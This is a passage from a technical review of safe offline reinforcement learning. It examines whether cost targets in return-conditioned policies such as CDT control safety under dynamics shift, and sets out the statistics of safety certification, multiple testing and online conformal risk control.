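By contrast, the abstract of *Safe-CDT* presents a 150-run target sweep under environment shift as support for using the cost target as a control at deployment. The abstract doesn't give a slope, a range of costs or an interval, so the result could be anything from a slope near 1 to a weak correlation in which the cost never reached the budget.

If CG1 and CG2 are CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, the only DSRL tasks that fit the labels, then the two papers report very different costs on the same tasks. Safe-CDT's average cost on CG2 was 8.56, while CDT trained directly on CarGoal2 data had costs between 57 and 65 in Haroon and Fleming's sweep.

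The difference in budgets doesn't explain this. Safe-CDT used a budget of 30 and Haroon and Fleming used 25, but CDT's costs on both tasks exceed even the higher budget.

Changes to the policy are a more likely explanation. Haroon and Fleming did not change CDT's weights during their sweep, whereas Safe-CDT added reweighting and finetuning. Finetuning could have worked like retraining on a certified selection, which reduced CDT's cost on CarGoal1 to between 5 and 12 at the tighter limit. Reweighting individual actions is a less likely explanation because safe actions would need to be weighted so heavily. In the constructed example above, completing 20 steps safely 90 per cent of the time requires weighting the safe action 60 times as heavily as the risky one, and 1,000 steps would require weighting it about 3,000 times as heavily.

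Safe-CDT may also have lowered the return target or become very cautious. Its cost of 8.56 is about half that of the safest method in Haroon and Fleming's main comparison on CarGoal2. That method imitated only safe episodes and had a cost of 16.4.

The most consistent reading is that the cost target works on some logs and fails on others, and that Safe-CDT's low cost comes more from its other changes than from the target. A strong slope in the 150-run sweep, measured with frozen weights on CG2, would be evidence against this reading.

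### A decisive test

No published sweep of cost targets includes results for a frozen policy under changed dynamics. Haroon and Fleming kept the dynamics the same, and the two CarGoal levels differ mainly in their obstacles.

A better experiment would start with one task where the cost target works, such as PointCircle2, and one where it fails, such as CarGoal1. The experimenter would train CDT several times on each log, freeze the weights, and then weaken the simulated robot's motors by 0, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. At each level, every policy would run for 100 episodes with each combination of five return targets and five cost targets. That is 10,000 episodes per policy, which is feasible in simulation.

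Every pair of targets should be tested on the same starting layouts, so that the effect of an easy layout isn't mistaken for the effect of a good target. The results should give the return, cost and violation rate for each pair, with intervals that cover variation between training runs and between episodes. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 100 independent episodes is uncertain by about 6 points either way, which is twice the total change in cost on CarGoal1.

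The unshifted CarGoal1 grid would show whether lowering the return target can reduce the cost when lowering the cost target could not. The shifted grids would show how the response changes as the motors weaken. If the slopes persist and a safe pair of targets remains at every level, recalibration is enough. If the cost still responds but its minimum rises above the budget, the operator needs a different policy. If the slopes fade as the shift grows, changing the target will no longer control the cost when the operator most needs it to.

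## What the safety guarantees assume and how many trial episodes they need

An operator who calls a pair of targets safe might mean that its average cost is within the budget, that few episodes exceed the budget, or that no episode exceeded it during the search. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Three safety promises

The constrained decision problem asks only for an average cost within the budget. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often they can be high when the average is low:

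$$P(C \ge b) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{b}.$$

If the mean cost of 8.56 for *Safe-CDT* were the true mean, up to 28.5 per cent of episodes could reach the budget of 30. The share would be that high if those episodes each had a cost of exactly 30 and the rest had a cost of zero. The actual share may be much smaller, but the operator would have to count violations to find out.

Conversely, a guarantee on the violation rate does not ensure a low average cost. If 5 per cent of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the violation rate is low but the average cost is 50.

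The strictest guarantee is that no episode exceeds the budget during the search. If every tested pair had a violation rate of 1 per cent, a search of 200 episodes would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one violation. PLS guarantees only that every pair it tests probably has an average cost within the budget. Liu and colleagues say that avoiding violations altogether is still a challenge for CDT.

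Confirming an average can take many episodes if the operator assumes nothing about how costs vary. One standard tool is the empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \bar C + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7M\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar C$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the cost over $n$ episodes, and $M$ is the largest possible cost. Ant-Run has 200 steps, so $M = 200$ if each step costs at most 1. After 20 episodes, with $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 91, although the budget is 20. Reducing that term to 2 takes about 860 episodes.

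PLS uses only 20 episodes per pair because it assumes Gaussian noise and also learns about each pair from its neighbours. Its guarantee depends on those assumptions. *Certified Safety Curation* applied an empirical Bernstein bound to its trained policies and certified that the average cost was within budget on ten of fifteen tasks, although the measured average was within budget on twelve.

### PLS's assumptions after a dynamics shift

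Theorem 1 of Wachi and colleagues justifies using a smooth Gaussian model, but it assumes that the log and the trial episodes come from the same environment. On the wet track, a request for (84, 12) produces (84, 24). The extra cost of 12 comes from the weather, which the theorem doesn't account for, so it no longer justifies the model.

The realised cost may still vary smoothly with the targets. The proofs by Wachi and colleagues use an identity that expresses the difference between two policies' average totals as a sum over steps. Each term compares the future totals that the two policies' action choices would lead to at that step. Suppose that moving the targets by a distance $d$ changes the probability of any set of actions by at most $\kappa d$, whatever the history. Since the future cost is at most $H$, the identity implies

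$$|J_c(z) - J_c(z')| \le \kappa H^2\, d(z,z').$$

This holds for any transition probabilities, so a shift does not by itself make the cost jump. But it requires the network to respond smoothly to its targets, even in unfamiliar states. The bound is also too loose to supply the limit $L$ that the search needs. With 200 steps and $\kappa = 0.001$, it allows the cost to change by 40 per unit of distance.

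PLS's safety theorem can still apply after a shift, but only if the cost model, the limit $L$ and the safety of the starting pair all hold in the deployment environment. Suppose every cost doubles and the operator keeps a kernel tuned to the old costs. If measurement noise is small, every confidence interval is half as wide as it should be, so a multiplier of 5 gives only the protection that 2.5 should give. The upper bound on the chance of error for one candidate in one round rises from about 4 in a million to about 4 in 100. With 100 candidates, the combined bound exceeds 100 per cent and so provides no guarantee.

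This weakness also affects related searches when the dynamics don't shift. SafeOpt's usual guarantee needs an upper limit on a norm of the constraint function, which measures how sharply the function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that setting the limit too low easily leads to violations, while setting it too high can leave the search stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports no known way to derive a valid limit from typical engineering knowledge, and proposes using a noise limit and a Lipschitz constant like $L$ instead. PLS avoids the norm by treating the cost function as a random draw from a Gaussian process, but the operator still has to choose a suitable kernel.

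Even a starting pair with low targets can be unsafe after a shift, as on the version of the wet track where ten slow laps cost 20 and the budget is 12. Trials can reveal this, but only after the unsafe episodes have happened. PLS starts every pair's cost interval at $[0, b]$ and keeps only the overlap with each new interval. If the trials put the starting pair's cost between 17 and 23, that interval does not overlap $[0, 12]$. The pseudocode has no step for this case, but the operator should treat it as a reason to stop.

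### Testing several targets

Each extra target adds another chance of error. Suppose an operator tests ten unsafe pairs, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent if the tests are independent, and can be as high as 50 per cent if they are not.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of error $\delta$ by the number of tests $m$. To keep the total at 5 per cent over ten pairs, each pair has to pass a test with an error chance of 0.5 per cent. Suppose the operator accepts a pair only after $n$ episodes without a violation. To limit the violation rate to $p$, the earlier formula for clean episodes then requires

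$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} .$$

The table gives the number of clean episodes required for each pair when $\delta = 0.05$.

| Highest accepted violation rate | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 757 |

When ten pairs are tested instead of one, each pair needs more episodes, but less than twice as many. At a limit of 10 per cent, the ten pairs still take 510 episodes in total if all of them pass. PLS already corrects for multiple tests in its confidence multiplier, which covers all candidates and rounds.

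Fixed-sequence testing, which *Certified Safety Curation* uses to select training data, avoids dividing the 5 per cent error allowance among the pairs. The operator orders the pairs beforehand, for example from most to least cautious, then tests each in turn at the full 5 per cent and stops at the first failure. An unsafe pair can be approved only if the first unsafe pair in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent.

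If each pair has to complete 29 episodes without a violation, the first violation ends the whole search. The operator therefore causes at most one violation, though it could be a large one, and does not need to start from a pair already known to be safe. However, a single unlucky episode can end the search too early.

Choosing the best-looking result creates a further bias. Suppose ten pairs all have a true average cost of 21, just over the budget of 20, and the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 10. If each pair is tested for 20 episodes and the measured averages are roughly normal, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them is within the budget. The lowest of the ten measured averages is expected to be about 17.6.

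*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) measured a similar effect in three engineering problems where an optimiser relied on a learned model of a constraint. A safety margin based on the model's errors on held-out data was meant to cover 90 per cent of cases. It covered 89.5 to 99 per cent of random inputs, but its coverage of the decisions the optimiser selected fell below 90 per cent in 26 of 30 runs, and was as low as 17 per cent. On two of the problems, the margin barely reduced constraint violations, from 48.8 to 48.5 per cent of decisions on one and from 50.7 to 48.5 per cent on the other.

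An operator can remove this bias by choosing a pair first and then testing it on fresh episodes. The final test needs no correction for the selection because it covers only one pair. However, checking the results more than once does require a correction, because deciding after 20 episodes, and again after 40 if the first result was unclear, gives an unsafe pair two chances to pass.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that some standard guarantees assume independent data from one distribution, but a policy updated between tests depends on past data and affects the data that follow. Freezing the policy avoids this problem at any fixed pair of targets, as long as the environment stays the same.

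### When the dynamics keep changing

Trial episodes are evidence only about the environment in which they ran. If a robot's motors wear out gradually, a pair that passed a month ago may no longer be safe. PLS's intervals can only narrow, so old trials keep constraining them even after the environment changes. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) notes that standard safe searches assume safe decisions stay safe, and it extends one of these searches to changing conditions.

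Another remedy is to treat old measurements as less certain, commonly by multiplying the covariance between measurements from rounds $i$ and $j$ by $(1-\epsilon)^{|i-j|/2}$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the standard deviation for a pair measured perfectly 35 rounds ago is back to 71 per cent of its original value. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) used a kernel that discounts old measurements in a similar way to tune a controller while its dynamics drifted. As a result, the search learned more slowly, and on average it met its stopping criterion in only 74 of 300 rounds.

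Forgetting also makes the safe set shrink. An untested pair's upper bound rises over time, and eventually even the starting pair's bound exceeds the budget, so the operator must keep running trial episodes just to maintain the guarantee. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describes safe search under changing conditions as under-explored.

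If the dynamics can change arbitrarily, past episodes cannot guarantee that the next one will be safe. The operator has to either assume a limit on how fast the dynamics change or accept a guarantee that holds only over the long run.

### Online risk control

Online risk control provides such a long-run guarantee by adjusting one number after every observation. An early version comes from conformal inference, which uses a predictor's past errors to build a range that should contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. Ordinary conformal inference assumes exchangeable data, meaning the order of observations carries no information, and drift violates this assumption.

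Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed error level $\alpha$ with one that changes over time:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next range. Whatever the data, the error rate over $T$ rounds satisfies

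$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With their experimental settings, $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate within 5 percentage points of its goal after 3,620 rounds. A step size ten times larger reduces this to 380 rounds but makes the ranges fluctuate more. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the choice of step size.

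*Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) notes that periodic recalibration lags behind drift and provides no guarantee between updates, while the online rule, which adjusts continuously, keeps its long-run guarantee for any sequence of data.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, applied the same idea directly to decisions. Let $\lambda_t$ control how aggressive a decision is, let $\ell_t$ be the resulting loss between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable average loss. The update is

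$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

The theorem requires a value $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ with a particular property. Whenever $\lambda$ stays at or below it for $K$ rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happens in the environment. The starting value must also be no lower than $\lambda^{\text{safe}} - \eta$. Then, for every $t \ge K$,

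$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_s \le \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

No published work appears to apply this rule to the return or cost targets of a return-conditioned policy, so its use here is an inference. Let $\lambda$ be the cost target, and let the loss be 1 if an episode exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy drives on the wet track, receives its targets only at the start, and uses the logged pair whose cost is closest to $\lambda$ without exceeding it. If the budget is 12, the accepted violation rate is 10 per cent and $\eta = 2$, a violation lowers the target by 1.8 and an episode within the budget raises it by 0.2.

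The first three episodes, with targets of 12, 10.2 and 8.4, have costs of 24, 20 and 16, all over the budget. With a target of 6.6, the policy drives three fast laps and stays within the budget. The target then rises gradually to 8, where another violation lowers it to 6.2. From then on, one episode in ten exceeds the budget. After 40 episodes, the violation rate in this example is 15 per cent, below the theorem's limit of about 17.5 per cent.

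The controller therefore keeps returning to an unsafe target even after it has found a safe one. If the operator sets $\varepsilon$ to 0, the target never rises, so it stops at 6 after three violations but stays there when the track dries.

The rule can control the average cost instead. The loss is then the episode's cost divided by the largest possible cost, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget divided by that same maximum. Either way, the guarantee applies to the average over all episodes so far, so violations can still come in bursts.

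The rule also fails if no target is safe. If even slow laps have a cost of 2, the controller keeps lowering the cost target without bringing the cost within the budget. The operator could make the lowest setting switch to a safe fallback policy or refuse to run. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts a rule for switching from a task policy to a backup, but does not certify that the backup is safe.

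*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which raises a penalty weight by 0.01 after an episode that violates a constraint and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise. The step sizes matter because equal increases and decreases cancel out only when half the episodes are violations, unless the weight reaches a limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) is the closest link to PLS. It combines online conformal prediction with a search like SafeOpt's because the norm limit SafeOpt requires is hard to set in practice.

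### Simulators, cautious targets and refusing to deploy

A simulator can test thousands of episodes without real violations. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of their method for this setting. It chooses the highest $\lambda$ whose average loss over $n$ calibration episodes is at most

$$\varepsilon - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}.$$

For an accepted violation rate of 10 per cent, nine clean episodes are enough, compared with 29 in the table above. But the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still lead to a target with a violation rate above 10 per cent, whereas the test with 29 episodes limits the chance of approving such a target to 5 per cent.

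The method also assumes that raising the target never lowers the loss and that simulated and real episodes are exchangeable. If the simulator's next-state probabilities are wrong by even 0.001 at each step, the average cost over 200 steps can be off by up to about 20, which was the whole budget in the main PLS experiments. It is safer to use the simulator to order the targets and then confirm the chosen pair with real episodes.

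Keeping a cautious target from the start requires the fewest trials. On the original wet track, the pair (60, 0) produces ten slow laps with zero cost, but its return is 12 points below the best achievable within the budget. A low target gives no protection if the policy doesn't follow it, so the operator still has to test the target. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes a related approach, starting from a policy known to be safe and limiting how far a new policy may depart from it.

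If no target passes, the operator should be able to refuse deployment. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) includes this option in a "deployment contract", which specifies an acceptable level of risk, an acceptable rate of wrong approvals and a fallback policy. Its guarantee assumes that the policy under test is exchangeable with those used to calibrate the certifier, which no longer holds if the policy was chosen beforehand because it looked best.

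A strict test will also reject many acceptable targets. If the limit on the violation rate is 10 per cent, a pair whose true rate is 5 per cent has a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 episodes without a violation. If the operator runs 61 episodes and allows up to two violations, the chance of approving an unsafe pair is still below 5 per cent, and the acceptable pair passes 41 per cent of the time.
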